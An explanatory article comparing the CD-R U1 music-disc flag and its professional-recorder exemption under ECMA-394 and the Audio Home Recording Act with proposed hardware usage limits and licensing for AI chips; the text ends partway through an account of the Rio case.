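# Usage flags in hardware: the CD-R music disc bit, its professional exemption, and proposed usage limits on AI chips

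## What a usage flag is and why it is being discussed for AI chips

A usage flag is a mark that a manufacturer sets on a product and that a device reads to determine whether it may proceed. Blank recordable compact discs carry a one-bit flag, named U1, which shows whether home music recorders may write on the disc. More recently, researchers and legislators have proposed related limits for the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. Under the stricter proposals, a chip would slow down or stop when used for anything an authority had not permitted.

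With CDs, the flag is on the blank disc, a consumable that a separate machine reads. Most of the AI proposals involve no consumable. Instead, the chip checks its own state or a permission issued to it. A disc maker sets the flag once, at the factory, and it never changes. A chip's permission can expire, so someone has to keep issuing new ones, which gives them some continuing control over a machine that another person owns.

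### The disc and the recorder

A recordable CD, or CD-R, is a plastic disc that a user can write once and read any number of times. Philips and Sony developed the format, and the first blanks appeared in 1988. A blank has a spiral groove and a layer of dye. A recorder has a laser strong enough to change the dye, and it heats spots along the groove so that they reflect less light. An ordinary CD player later reads the pattern of bright and dim spots as music or data. The factory moulds a slight wobble into the groove, which keeps the laser on track and encodes a running time code and some facts about the disc. The usage flag is one of those facts, so it is on the disc before anyone records to it.

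The published standard for the format, Ecma International's *Recordable Compact Disc Systems CD-R Multi-Speed* (2010), divides recorders into two classes. A consumer CD-recorder is one its maker designed for consumer use and solely for recording CD audio, in practice a home stereo component. Every other recorder counts as a professional CD-recorder. All recorders must read the flag and act on it. Consumer recorders may write only on discs flagged for consumer use, while professional recorders may write on either kind.

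### The four parts of a gate

That short passage of the standard contains a complete gate, meaning the whole arrangement by which a flag controls what people can do. A gate has four parts:

- the flag itself;
- a device that reads it;
- a rule that states what the device must refuse;
- an exempt class, the devices or users to which the rule does not apply.

On a CD-R music disc, the flag is a bit in the groove. Recorders read this bit and must not write on an uncleared disc, but professional recorders are exempt.

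A usage flag has no effect unless the device that reads it enforces it. For example, most full-size SD memory cards have a small sliding tab on one edge that marks the card as read-only when it is in the lock position. The tab is not connected to the card's circuits, so the card cannot enforce the lock itself. A switch in the camera's card slot senses the tab, and the camera does not save new pictures if the card is locked. Some devices ignore the tab and write to the card anyway, and others let the user override it.

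A device may proceed despite a usage flag because it ignores the flag or because it is exempt, and the result can look the same. A card reader that writes on a locked card has no permission to do so, and the remedy is better enforcement against makers or tougher hardware. A professional CD-recorder that writes on an uncleared disc is following the standard, so enforcement would not help, and only a narrower exemption would prevent it.

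### AI chips, firmware and digital signatures

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or widely used for training and running AI models. Training means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its output improves. Almost all of that work is simple arithmetic that a chip can do in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed to draw images for computer games, suit this work well. Nvidia is the best-known GPU designer.

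These chips come in two broad kinds. Data-centre chips sit in racks by the thousand, with fast links that let many work on one model at once. Consumer chips go into personal computers, mostly for games, but they do the same sort of arithmetic and can train and run smaller models. The two kinds are fairly distinct commercially but less so in law. When the United States tightened its export controls on AI chips in October 2023, it began to require permission to export certain consumer GPUs as well, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

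Nearly every proposal refers to firmware, the software that a manufacturer stores inside a device to run its hardware. Firmware works below the operating system and applications, and the user rarely sees it. In a CD recorder, it typically reads the disc's data and determines whether writing starts. Firmware matters to a gate because it is easier to change than a rule etched into a chip's circuits, which lasts for the life of the chip, and harder to remove than an ordinary program, which the owner can delete. A manufacturer can usually update firmware after sale to fix a faulty rule, so the rule is only as secure as the control over who may install updates.

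That control usually relies on a digital signature. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching number, the public key. A calculation on the message and the private key produces the signature, which does not hide the message. Anyone with the public key can run a second calculation that succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed that exact message. If even one digit of the message changes, the check fails. A device with the maker's public key in permanent memory can therefore reject firmware that the maker never signed, and it needs no network connection to do so.

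The same technique works for permissions. A regulator could sign the statement "chip number 4471 may perform this much computation". The chip could then verify the statement, count its own operations and stop at the limit. This is called offline licensing. The CD-R standard has nothing comparable. Each block of data in the groove carries an error-detecting code, which catches misreadings but doesn't prove who set the flag.

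CNAS uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for secure components, in or attached to AI chips, that help to restrict use or verify compliance, and it points to similar technology already in use. Apple's iPhone has hardware that blocks unauthorised applications. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Some chip firms sell "operating licenses" under which they can remotely switch off certain features. The AI proposals are new in their purpose and in the possibility that a government would decide which uses a chip blocks.

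### Three things that resemble a usage flag

The mechanism that most resembles the usage flag is the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS), which is found in the same CD recorders. Ecma International requires consumer recorders to check the disc flag and also to apply SCMS, which lets them copy an original recording but not copy the copy. The standard lists these requirements separately. SCMS relies on a copy-control signal that travels with the music, while the usage flag belongs to the blank disc and is the same whatever the user plans to record. If a guitarist records her own song on a consumer recorder using a blank sold for computer data, SCMS allows this because she isn't copying anyone's disc, but the recorder still refuses because of the blank. If she buys a music blank and tries to duplicate a friend's digital copy of a commercial album, the recorder accepts the disc but SCMS blocks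 the recording.

A contract can also limit how a product is used, but it relies on the buyer keeping a promise. A software company may sell a cheap edition "for students only" that installs on any computer. An office that buys it has broken the agreement and may face a bill or a lawsuit, but the program still runs. Export law on AI chips has so far worked in much the same way. It restricts what people may do with the chips, but the chips work for anyone who has them. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian front company to buy 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. The smuggler kept the chips in a nearby data centre long enough to satisfy inspectors, then illegally sent them on to China.

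A speed cap is a third kind of limit. A chip that its designer has slowed down is slow for every user and every purpose, with no flag to read and no exempt class. The CD groove also holds figures for the lowest and highest speeds at which the disc is meant to be tested. Those figures bear on how fast a recorder should write, whereas the usage flag determines whether a consumer recorder may write at all. With AI chips the distinction can be less clear. One idea that CNAS lists would restrict fast communication to a certain number of chips, so that a buyer could not join thousands of them together to train a leading model, and would let the exporter change the settings later. This is a speed cap if the settings stay fixed, but it becomes a gate if the exporter relaxes them for approved customers, because there is then a permission to check and a class of users exempt from the limit.

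### What each limit is for

The CD scheme's modest commercial aim was to separate discs sold for home music recording from discs sold for other work. In the United States, the price of a music disc includes a royalty for the music industry. Without the flag, owners of home recorders could have bought the cheaper data discs instead.

Advocates of limits on AI chips have larger aims, the most immediate of which is enforcing export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but CNAS reports that neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. Exporters check buyers against an official blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a new shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose one and add it to the list. A chip that needed its permission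 renewed periodically would lose its value to a smuggler when the permission expired. Chip makers might also benefit. In October 2023 the US Department of Commerce asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models "with capabilities of concern", and suggested that chips with such hardware could be exempt from some of the export restrictions.

Another reason to consider usage flags on AI chips is to help enforce domestic safety rules. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations on decimal numbers) to train. Regulators rely on developers to report that figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of checking it. A meter on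 the chip could provide one, and a meter tied to a limit could stop training at the threshold.

International agreements raise the same problem between states that have less reason to trust each other. Ansari surveys proposals for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and for a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would rely on computation caps, offline licences and registers of chips. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms, and those a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and built-in enforcement, are the least mature. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes for metering. That is a good reason to look closely at the CD-R, which has a published rule and decades of machines that followed it.

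The Chip Security Act, the measure closest to becoming law, would require less than a usage limit. Members of the US Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted them. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. Another option is a location check, in which the chip answers a signal and the delay shows roughly how far away it can be. The check doesn't stop the chip from computing, and it would become part of a usage limit only if a further rule required chips to stop working in the wrong place.

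The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that people at Nvidia had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports both statements and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account. The annual defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year takes language from the Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

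## The U1 bit: how a blank disc tells a recorder whether it may write

Blank CD-Rs sold for music and for computer data look alike. According to *What is the Red Book?*, a guide to CD recording, buyers have to tell them apart by logo, and home music recorders accept only discs with the "Compact Disc Digital Audio Recordable" logo or its equivalent for rewritable discs. The recorder identifies the disc type by the U1 bit in the groove, which is 1 on a music disc and 0 on a data disc. Ecma International's CD-R standard, ECMA-394, specifies how the factory encodes that bit and how a recorder must respond to it.

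### The wobble in the groove

The groove spirals outwards from near the centre of the disc, with neighbouring turns about 1.6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) apart. It swings about 30 nanometres to either side of its path, roughly a fiftieth of the distance between turns. Each full swing takes up 54 to 64 micrometres of groove.

To read the wobble, a recorder turns its laser down to less than 0.7 milliwatts, which is too weak to mark the dye; writing at four times normal speed takes 7 to 14 milliwatts. The reflected light falls on two halves of a detector, and when the laser spot is off-centre, one half receives more light than the other. The recorder subtracts one reading from the other. Slow changes in the difference mean the spot is drifting, so the recorder steers it back. The wobble appears as a much faster ripple in the same signal.

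At a CD's normal playing speed, the ripple swings 22,050 times a second (22.05 kilohertz). Its first use is to control the motor. The swings are the same length everywhere on the disc, so a recorder that holds the ripple at this frequency moves the laser along the groove at a constant speed, even though the disc must turn more slowly when the laser is near the outer edge. At 48 times normal speed, the recorder aims for 48 times that frequency, a little over a million swings a second.

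### From wobble to bits

The wobble also carries data. The factory varies its frequency by about 1 kilohertz above or below 22.05 kilohertz. FM radio uses the same method, frequency modulation, to carry sound. Each bit takes seven cycles of the wobble, which gives 3,150 bits a second. The frequency changes at the start of every bit, and again halfway through if the bit is a 1.

U1 occupies seven swings of the wobble, which take up less than half a millimetre of groove. The wobble changes frequency in the middle of that stretch on a music disc but not on a data disc.

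The bits come in frames of 42, and 75 frames pass the laser each second (75 × 42 = 3,150). Each frame is between 16 and 19 millimetres long and has the same layout:

| Bits | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | A synchronisation pattern that marks the start of the frame |
| 5–12 | Minutes |
| 13–20 | Seconds |
| 21–28 | Frame number within the second, from 0 to 74 |
| 29–42 | Error check |

The synchronisation pattern breaks the rule about when the wobble changes pace, so a recorder cannot confuse it with data. The rest of the frame is mostly a time code, called Absolute Time In Pre-groove (ATIP), which a recorder uses to find its place on a blank disc. A frame with the time code 12 minutes, 30 seconds and 15 frames lies where that moment of a recording will be written.

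### How a clock reading makes room for a flag

ATIP stores each decimal digit as four bits, so a two-digit number takes one byte (eight bits). The number 42, for example, is 0100 for the 4 and 0010 for the 2. Seconds never go above 59, and 5 is 0101, so the first bit of the seconds byte is always 0 in a valid time. The frame number never goes above 74, and 7 is 0111, so its first bit is always 0 as well.

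The standard uses these idle bits to mark frames that carry information about the disc instead of a time. When the minutes, seconds and frame bytes begin with 1, 0 and 1, the frame is called Special Information 1, and its other 21 bits describe the disc. The bits in the minutes byte include a suggested laser power, and one bit in the frame byte distinguishes CD-R discs from rewritable ones. The seven bits in the seconds byte, U1 to U7, are the Disc Application Code, which specifies what the disc may be used for.

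The seconds byte of this frame therefore starts with a fixed 0, followed by U1 and then the other six bits of the code. On an ordinary data disc all seven are 0, and the byte is 00000000. On a music disc U1 is 1 and the rest are 0, which gives 01000000. As a time, that would be 40 seconds, but the opening bits of the three bytes rule out that reading. The standard provides for four cases:

| Seconds byte | Kind of disc | Consumer recorder | Professional recorder |
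|---|---|---|---|
| 00000000 | General-purpose disc for restricted use | Must not write | May write |
| 00, then any other six bits | Special-purpose disc for restricted use | Must not write | For one registered application |
| 01000000 | Disc for unrestricted use | May write | May write |
| 01, then any other six bits | None: reserved for future standards | – | – |

The code sits in the lead-in area, a ring between 46 and 50 millimetres in diameter that will later hold the disc's table of contents. Every tenth frame there is a special frame, and three kinds alternate. Special Information 1 carries U1, and the other two give the start of the lead-in area and the end of the ordinary recording space. Special Information 1 therefore appears every 30 frames, or two and a half times a second at normal speed. In an example from Ecma International, the lead-in area starts at 97 minutes and 49 seconds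 on the ATIP clock. The lead-in area always ends at 100 minutes, so this one lasts 131 seconds and has room for about 327 copies of U1.

This much repetition makes sense because the standard allows up to a tenth of the frames in any ten seconds to contain errors, though no more than three in a row. Special frames are ten apart, so a permitted run of bad frames can spoil only one of them, and the next copy of the code comes less than half a second later.

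### Why the music disc is the "unrestricted" one

The names are confusing because the disc sold only for music is called "unrestricted use", while the ordinary blank that people buy for files, photographs and everything else is called "restricted use". "Restricted" refers to which recorders may write on the disc, not to what the buyer may put on it. Any recorder may write on an unrestricted disc, but only a professional recorder may write on a restricted one.

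An unrestricted disc can also hold computer files, if a professional recorder writes them. Ecma International's sample table of contents for a data disc includes a copy of the Disc Application Code from the groove. U1 is 1 in that copy, so the sample describes data recorded on the kind of blank sold for music.

Few buyers would have a reason to do this. Hugh Robjohns wrote in *Q. What's the difference between audio and data CD-Rs?* (*Sound on Sound*) that the copyright levy makes music blanks slightly more expensive.

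### What the standard requires of recorders

When someone puts an ordinary data blank into a home stereo recorder, the machine finds the groove, brings the disc up to speed and decodes a Special Information 1 frame. U1 is 0 in that frame, so the recorder must not write to the disc. The standard lets the manufacturer decide how to tell the user why.

A professional recorder must go through the same steps but may write whether U1 is 0 or 1. The code limits it too, though, on special-purpose discs, where U1 is 0 and the next six bits are not all 0. Six bits allow 63 such codes, which companies can register with Philips. If a maker of hospital scanners registered one for discs that hold patients' images, those discs would be for that application only, and an office worker's CD burner would have to take the code into account even though the burner belongs to the exempt class. The standard describes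 special-purpose discs as "meant for" their registered application, which is softer than its rule that consumer recorders are "only allowed" to write on unrestricted discs. It doesn't specify what a professional recorder must do if the user wants to use a special-purpose disc for something else.

A recorder would have to read this frame even if it held no usage flag. The best laser power varies with the disc, the recorder and the speed, so a recorder makes test marks in a reserved area before it starts recording. The suggested power in Special Information 1 is the starting value for those tests at normal speed. A manufacturer could therefore make a recorder obey U1 by adding a rule to the firmware that already decoded the frame, without an extra sensor.

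Recorders in both classes must also write an identifying code on their discs. The code gives the manufacturer, the model and a number unique to that unit, such as "PHI CR 27 87532". A consumer recorder must write it in among the music about every eight seconds. A professional recorder that can write computer data is exempt from the U1 rule, but it must still put its code in an area near the centre of the disc that holds a record of what has been written. The list of duties contains no such requirement, however, for a professional recorder that writes only music.

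### Why a home computer's burner is "professional"

The effect of these rules depends on exactly how the two classes of recorder are defined. Ecma International defines a consumer recorder as one "designed and manufactured for consumer use and solely for recording signals" in the music CD format, and a professional recorder as one "designed and manufactured for professional use".

The CD burner in a family's computer counts as a professional recorder. Its maker designed it for consumers, but it also writes files, so it is not "solely" for music and fails one of the two tests for a consumer recorder. Nobody designed it for professional use either, so the definitions, taken literally, leave it out of both categories. It is professional because of a note to the definition of a professional recorder: "this professional category includes all CD-recorders other than" consumer ones.

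Whether a recorder counts as consumer or professional depends only on how the manufacturer designed it, not on the owner's occupation or what they record. A sound engineer who buys a home stereo recorder has to buy music blanks for it, while a teenager who copies songs on the family computer can use the cheapest blanks in the shop, because the computer's drive counts as professional.

The exempt class also includes professional studio recorders. Paul White, reviewing studio equipment for *Sound on Sound*, reported that Tascam's CD-RW5000 recorded on regular CD-Rs, while consumer machines needed the more expensive consumer discs. He added that a professional machine would probably work out cheaper, or at least faster, for anyone who used a lot of blanks. White also named computer drives and consumer recorders as the cheapest equipment for making music CDs. Of those two, only computer drives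 were exempt from the disc check.

The standard could have put every recorder made for home use in the consumer class, whatever else it could write. But then a home computer could have saved files only on music blanks, and people would have paid a music levy to back up their letters. The word "solely" prevents this, but it also exempts the same computer when it records music. The exemption has to cover both uses because the recorder checks the disc before it writes anything, and U1 contains no information about what the user is about to record.

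### The speed condition

A disc meant for music may carry U1 = 1 only if it also works at normal recording speed (1x), twice that speed (2x) and four times that speed (4x). ECMA-394 covers six types of disc, with top recording speeds from 16x to 48x. All six must work at 2x and 4x so that older recorders can use them, but 1x is optional. The additional requirement for U1 = 1 is therefore that the disc works at 1x, and its manufacturer must test it at that speed.

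Ecma International gives no reason for this. The likely reason is that a home stereo recorder often has to record vinyl or a radio broadcast at normal speed (1x), as it plays, and a high-speed data disc that nobody had tested at that speed might give a poor result.

On such a disc, the refusal protects the user as well as the levy. But a data disc may pass the 1x test and still have U1 = 0, because passing is necessary for U1 = 1 but not sufficient. A factory could make two blanks from the same plastic and dye, with the same range of speeds, and give them different values of U1. A consumer recorder would then have to refuse one of them for no technical reason.

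### Fixed at the factory, with no proof of origin

U1 is part of the shape of the groove, and writing changes only the dye, so the bit stays as the factory set it. The standard requires the groove's wobble to remain readable after recording, though it allows a weaker signal than on a blank. A recorder needs that signal whenever it adds to a partly filled disc. If the disc will take further batches of recordings, the recorder must also copy the Disc Application Code into the table of contents, as on the sample data disc.

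The only check on the code itself is the 14 bits at the end of each frame, a cyclic redundancy check. The factory chooses those bits so that the 38 bits of time or disc data and check bits, treated as one long binary number, divide exactly by a fixed pattern. (The division is of a special kind, in which digits never carry over.) The standard publishes the pattern as a polynomial:

P(X) = X¹⁴ + X¹² + X¹⁰ + X⁷ + X⁴ + X² + 1

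The recorder repeats the division on what it has read, and a remainder means it misread something. The method catches every error that affects a single bit, so a scratch that turned U1 alone from 0 to 1 would not make a data disc pass as a music disc. A completely scrambled frame would pass by chance about one time in 16,000.

This protects against dirt and scratches, but ECMA-394 describes no cryptographic check of U1. The groove also contains a code for the disc's manufacturer, part of which Philips issues, but the recorder can't verify that either. The standard sets aside 1,024 bytes "for copy protection purposes", in a block that professional recorders write near the centre of the disc, but doesn't define their contents or connect them with U1. The scheme therefore relies on disc makers to set the bit correctly and on recorder makers to obey it.

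## The professional exemption in copyright law, and how home computers fell outside the rules

A technical standard binds only the companies that choose to follow it, but in the United States, makers of home digital recorders also had to obey a statute, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The Act required them to include the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS), imposed a royalty on recorders and blank media, and barred copyright owners from suing people who copied music at home. Like the CD-R standard, it exempted professional machines. Home computers also fell outside the Act, but for a different reason, which later excluded portable music players as well.

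### The dispute over digital tape

Each time an ordinary cassette is copied, the copy has more hiss, and after a few rounds not many people want the result. Digital audio tape (DAT), which arrived in 1987, removed that limit because a digital copy of a digital copy sounds the same as the original.

Record companies estimated that home taping already cost them nearly $1 billion a year, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the Senate bill, *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992). The evidence for that figure was thin. The committee also cited the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, which found that four in ten people aged ten or older had taped music in 1988. But people who taped also bought more recordings than people who didn't, and the overall effect on sales was unclear. Joseph Smith, the president of Capitol-EMI Music, called the estimate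 "a very subjective number" at a February 1992 hearing, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1993).

It was also unclear whether home taping was illegal. In 1984 the Supreme Court had ruled that people could record free television broadcasts on Sony's Betamax machines to watch later. Electronics companies took the ruling to cover almost all home taping, while the music industry thought it covered only that kind of video recording.

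The record companies first wanted recorders that could not copy commercial recordings at all. CBS Records developed Copycode, which cut a narrow band of frequencies out of each recording. A chip in each recorder would detect the gap and stop the copy. Congress asked the National Bureau of Standards to test the system. *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (1992), the House Judiciary Committee's report on the House bill, lists the findings. Copycode harmed the sound, sometimes failed to prevent copying and was easy to circumvent. It also blocked copying of some recordings that had no protection.

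Record companies and electronics manufacturers agreed on SCMS as the replacement in Athens in July 1989, and a bill to require it in DAT recorders reached Congress the following April. Songwriters and music publishers opposed the bill because SCMS allows any number of copies from an original and the bill offered them no payment for those copies. In July 1990 they sued Sony and asked the court to ban imports of its DAT recorders and blank tapes. John Roach, the chairman of Tandy, which sold electronics through its Radio Shack shops, later told the House that the suit had chilled the whole industry. Capitol would not license its recordings for DAT.

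The two industries settled in June 1991. Manufacturers would install SCMS and pay a royalty, but professional models would be exempt from both. In return, nobody would sue the manufacturers or their customers over home taping. Songwriters and publishers dropped the case against Sony, and Congress turned the settlement into law the next year.

### What the Act requires

A recorder with SCMS checks whether anyone claims copyright in the music and whether the source is an original or already a copy. On a DAT cassette, it stores the result as a two-bit code:

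| Code on the tape | Meaning | What another home recorder may do |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | No claim of copyright | Copy it, and copy the copies |
| 11 | Copyright claimed; counts as an original | Copy it, but mark each copy 10 |
| 10 | Copyright claimed; already a copy | Nothing: it must refuse |

When someone tapes a CD, the recorder marks the cassette with the code 10, which means that other home recorders must not copy it. The owner can still make any number of these cassettes from the CD. Music from a vinyl record arrives as an analogue signal without codes, so the recorder marks the tape 11, which allows one more generation of copies. Digital music that arrives without copyright information is also treated as an original, a rule that became important in court.

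The final text of the Act, in Stanford University's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, accepts SCMS, any system that works the same way, and any other system the Secretary of Commerce certifies. It bans devices and services whose main purpose or effect is to get around such a system. A court may award up to $2,500 for each device.

The company that first makes or imports a product and distributes it in the United States pays the royalty. For a recorder, the rate is 2% of the transfer price, which is the manufacturer's selling price or the value at customs, not the retail price. The royalty on a recorder with a transfer price of $300 is therefore $6. The minimum is $1, so the royalty on a $40 recorder is $1 instead of 80 cents. The maximum is usually $8, or $12 for a unit that contains more than one recorder, so the royalty on a single $500 recorder is usually $8 instead of $10.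 The rate for blank media is 3% with no minimum or maximum, so the royalty on a disc with a transfer price of $1 is 3 cents.

The Copyright Office collects the money, and the Act sets how to divide it. Before the office deducts its costs, about $2.30 of the $6 from that $300 recorder would go to record companies and $1.54 to featured performers. Songwriters and music publishers would get $1 each, and the last 16 cents would go to session musicians and backing singers.

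The Senate Judiciary Committee counted 17 other countries that already charged for home copying by law. France charged roughly 25 cents per hour of playing time on blank tapes, and Sweden charged about 23 cents a tape. The French charge on an hour-long tape was about eight times what the United States would charge on a $1 disc.

In return for the royalty, the Act bars copyright infringement suits over making or selling the recorders and media it covers, and over consumers' use of them to copy music noncommercially. The Senate committee wanted this protection to apply even if a manufacturer had left out SCMS or failed to pay the royalty, because it thought it unfair for consumers to be sued over a breach somewhere in the supply chain.

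### How the disc flag came to mark the royalty

The Act does not mention the U1 bit or any other flag on a blank disc. The royalty applies to a blank disc if it counts as a "digital audio recording medium", which means that sellers market it primarily, or consumers use it most often, for copying music on a recorder that the Act covers. A disc does not count if sellers market it primarily, and consumers use it most often, for copying films, computer programs or databases.

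That test would be hard to apply to CD-Rs without the flag, since music and data discs look alike and a manufacturer cannot watch what buyers do. The flag settles most cases. Home stereo recorders must reject discs with U1 = 0, so almost all the blanks people use in them have U1 = 1. A company that sets the bit to 1 and prints the music logo on the packet is plainly selling to the market that owes the royalty, while one that leaves it at 0 can say its discs are for computers.

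The link between the flag and the royalty seems to come from the combination of the statute's definition and the industry's standard, because no clause of the Act makes the bit's value depend on payment. When a recorder reads U1 = 1, that value doesn't indicate whether anyone has paid.

The Senate committee considered marks on blank media, but only printed ones. A manufacturer might argue that it owed no royalties on its blanks because they were for recording studios. The committee suggested that a permanent mark showing that the product was not for retail sale, the lack of a retail bar code, and a separate model number would help to decide such a claim. The manufacturer had the burden of proof.

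The royalty alone would not have made music discs much more expensive. Wayne Green, who published *CD Review* magazine and spoke for a society of about 2,000 independent record companies, warned the House that mark-ups would at least double the royalty for buyers. On a $1 disc, that would turn a 3-cent royalty into at least 6 cents. This is consistent with Hugh Robjohns's remark that the levy made music blanks slightly more expensive. If American shops charged a much larger premium, the royalty can't explain most of it. Smaller production runs may have contributed. The flag itself may have too, because owners of home recorders could not switch to a cheaper kind of disc.

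### Who counts as a professional

Manufacturers do not have to include SCMS in a professional recorder or pay a royalty on it, so they had good reason to care about the definition. The bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved set three conditions. The machine had to be able to label its digital output as professional. Its packaging and advertising had to carry the letter "P" or the word "professional". The maker also had to design, build and market it for recording professionals, who would use it in their normal, lawful business.

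For the last of these, the bill listed eight factors. Some concerned the machine's features, such as professional connectors and a time code for matching sound to film, and its price compared with that of recorders with SCMS. Others concerned the content of the advertisements, where they appeared, which shops stocked the product and how many units the company made. The remaining two were the buyers' occupations and how they used the machine. The committee did not want any single factor to create a presumption either way.

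The House committee removed the "P" mark, the signal test and the eight factors when it shortened the bill from 57 pages to 28. Congress enacted the shorter definition, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media* reproduces. A "professional model product" is an audio recorder designed, built, sold and intended for use by "recording professionals" in their normal, lawful work. The recorder must also meet requirements that the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish by regulation".

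It is unclear whether the Commerce Department ever issued those requirements. If it did not, manufacturers have only the statute's general wording to follow, and the eight factors are at most a guide to what some members of Congress had in mind.

The CD-R standard uses "professional" far more broadly, for every recorder that is not a consumer machine made solely for music. Under the Act, a maker has to aim its product at recording professionals to qualify. A machine that mainly records something other than music is outside the Act altogether, but that does not make it professional. The two sets of rules often reach the same result by different routes:

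| Machine | Under the Act | Under the CD-R standard |
|---|---|---|
| Home stereo CD recorder | Needs SCMS and owes the royalty | Consumer: music blanks only |
| Studio recorder made and sold for recording professionals | Exempt as a professional model product | Professional: either kind of blank |
| Family computer with a CD burner | Outside the Act, because its main purpose is not copying music | Professional: either kind of blank |
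| Add-on burner sold mainly for copying music, but able to write files | Needs SCMS and owes the royalty, on the Senate committee's reading | Professional: either kind of blank |

The Act and the standard can classify an add-on burner differently. The Senate committee wrote that a separate device with its own recording function would fall under the Act if its primary purpose was copying music, even though the computer next to it would not. The standard would still class that burner as professional because it can also write files. Its owner could use the cheapest data discs even though the maker had paid a music royalty on the machine.

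### Objections from small producers

Frank Beacham, a journalist and radio producer, opposed the bill before the Senate in October 1991. The House did not let him testify at its hearing, so he sent written statements, which the House Judiciary Committee printed with its record. He argued that the bill would do nothing about serious pirates, who could buy professional equipment for slightly more. The bill described the intended users of exempt machines, but it did not require buyers to fit that description.

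Beacham also thought the exemption missed many of the professionals it was supposed to protect. He wrote that hundreds of radio stations used consumer DAT recorders and that people had made commercial CDs and film soundtracks on them. Sony had just announced the Scoopman, a seven-ounce digital recorder for reporters and business users, but it still had SCMS. Beacham had heard that Sony included it to keep to the spirit of the industry agreement. A reporter who needed several generations of copies to edit an interview could run into a limit that Congress meant for people who copied albums.

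Small studios had a similar problem. Beacham quoted a columnist in *TV Technology* who called SCMS "devastating" for semi-professionals because they could not afford exempt equipment. Even if they had recorded the music themselves through an analogue input, SCMS would block copying after two generations.

A conversation between Beacham and Roach shows how uncertain the boundary was. Beacham described a family album he might make on a Tandy computer, combining digital recordings of relatives' voices with photographs, and asked how he could get past the two-generation limit. According to Beacham, Roach replied that this was a professional application and that people should not do it on consumer equipment. Beacham then brought out Tandy's Radio Shack catalogue, which advertised the same kind of project to "even the average consumer".

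Green doubted that home taping did much harm. He told the House that about 1.5% of his magazine's readers had reported giving tapes to other people or receiving them. He also expected recording engineers to buy the cheaper consumer machines and disable the copy control. William Hughes, who chaired the hearing, had seen plenty of young people exchanging copies and was not persuaded that the harm was small.

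Beacham's point about pirates is hard to answer. A definition based on design and marketing is practical because a manufacturer knows both before it sells a machine, but it doesn't know who will own the machine in five years. The Senate's factors included buyers' occupations and actual uses, but these could only help classify a model and could not stop an owner from misusing an exempt one.

### Home computers and the "primary purpose" test

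The professional exemption mattered less than another part of the definitions. The Act covers a machine only if its maker designed or marketed its digital recording function for the "primary purpose" of copying music for private use. The Senate Judiciary Committee took that to mean more than half of the function's purposes. It applied the test to the recording function alone, so adding a radio to a stereo system did not exempt it. A typical personal computer fell outside the Act because people used its recording function mainly for data and programs.

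The bill already excluded dictation machines and answering machines, and in the same period the Senate committee excluded digital video recorders too. In February 1992 the Association of American Publishers complained that publishers of talking books would lose the right to sue people who copied their recordings at home, but would get no share of the royalty. Congress then excluded recordings that consist entirely of speech.

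The computer industry's trade association also asked for changes. It wrote to the Senate committee in November 1991 that the bill defined recordings so broadly that it could cover computer programs. The committee's version used a new term, "audiogram", for an object containing only sounds and minor accompanying material. The final Act calls this a "digital musical recording". Cary Sherman, a lawyer who appeared with the bill's supporters, told the House that experts from the computer and telecommunications industries had reviewed the text to make sure it would not accidentally affect those industries.

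Irwin Lebow, an engineer and former chief scientist at the Defense Communications Agency, told the same hearing that a storage device treats the digits of a Beethoven symphony exactly as it treats bank balances or airline timetables. He warned that a law covering general-purpose computers would penalise people who had no interest in copying music. If the law excluded them, a "determined pirate" could buy cheap computer equipment and copy as much as he liked. "But you have to figure how many people will do that," Lebow added.

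Probably very few people used home computers to copy music in 1992. O'Scannlain (1999), a judge on the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, recalled in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* that the music on one CD would once have filled hundreds of floppy discs, and that downloading a single song took hours. By 1999, the MP3 format had cut the size of a music file to about a twelfth, and faster connections were expected to deliver an hour of music in a few minutes.

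### The Rio case

The case concerned the Rio, a portable player about the size of an audio cassette. Its owner put MP3 files on a computer, from the internet or a CD, then sent them to the player through a cable. The Rio held about an hour of music, and its only output was sound through headphones. It could not send a file back to the computer or another device, although an owner could move a memory card from one Rio to another.

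The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) represented companies that controlled about 90% of US recorded music distribution. With the Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, it asked a California court to stop Diamond from making and selling the player. They argued that the Rio was a digital audio recording device without SCMS, and that Diamond owed royalties on it. The court denied a preliminary injunction in 1998, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the denial in June 1999.

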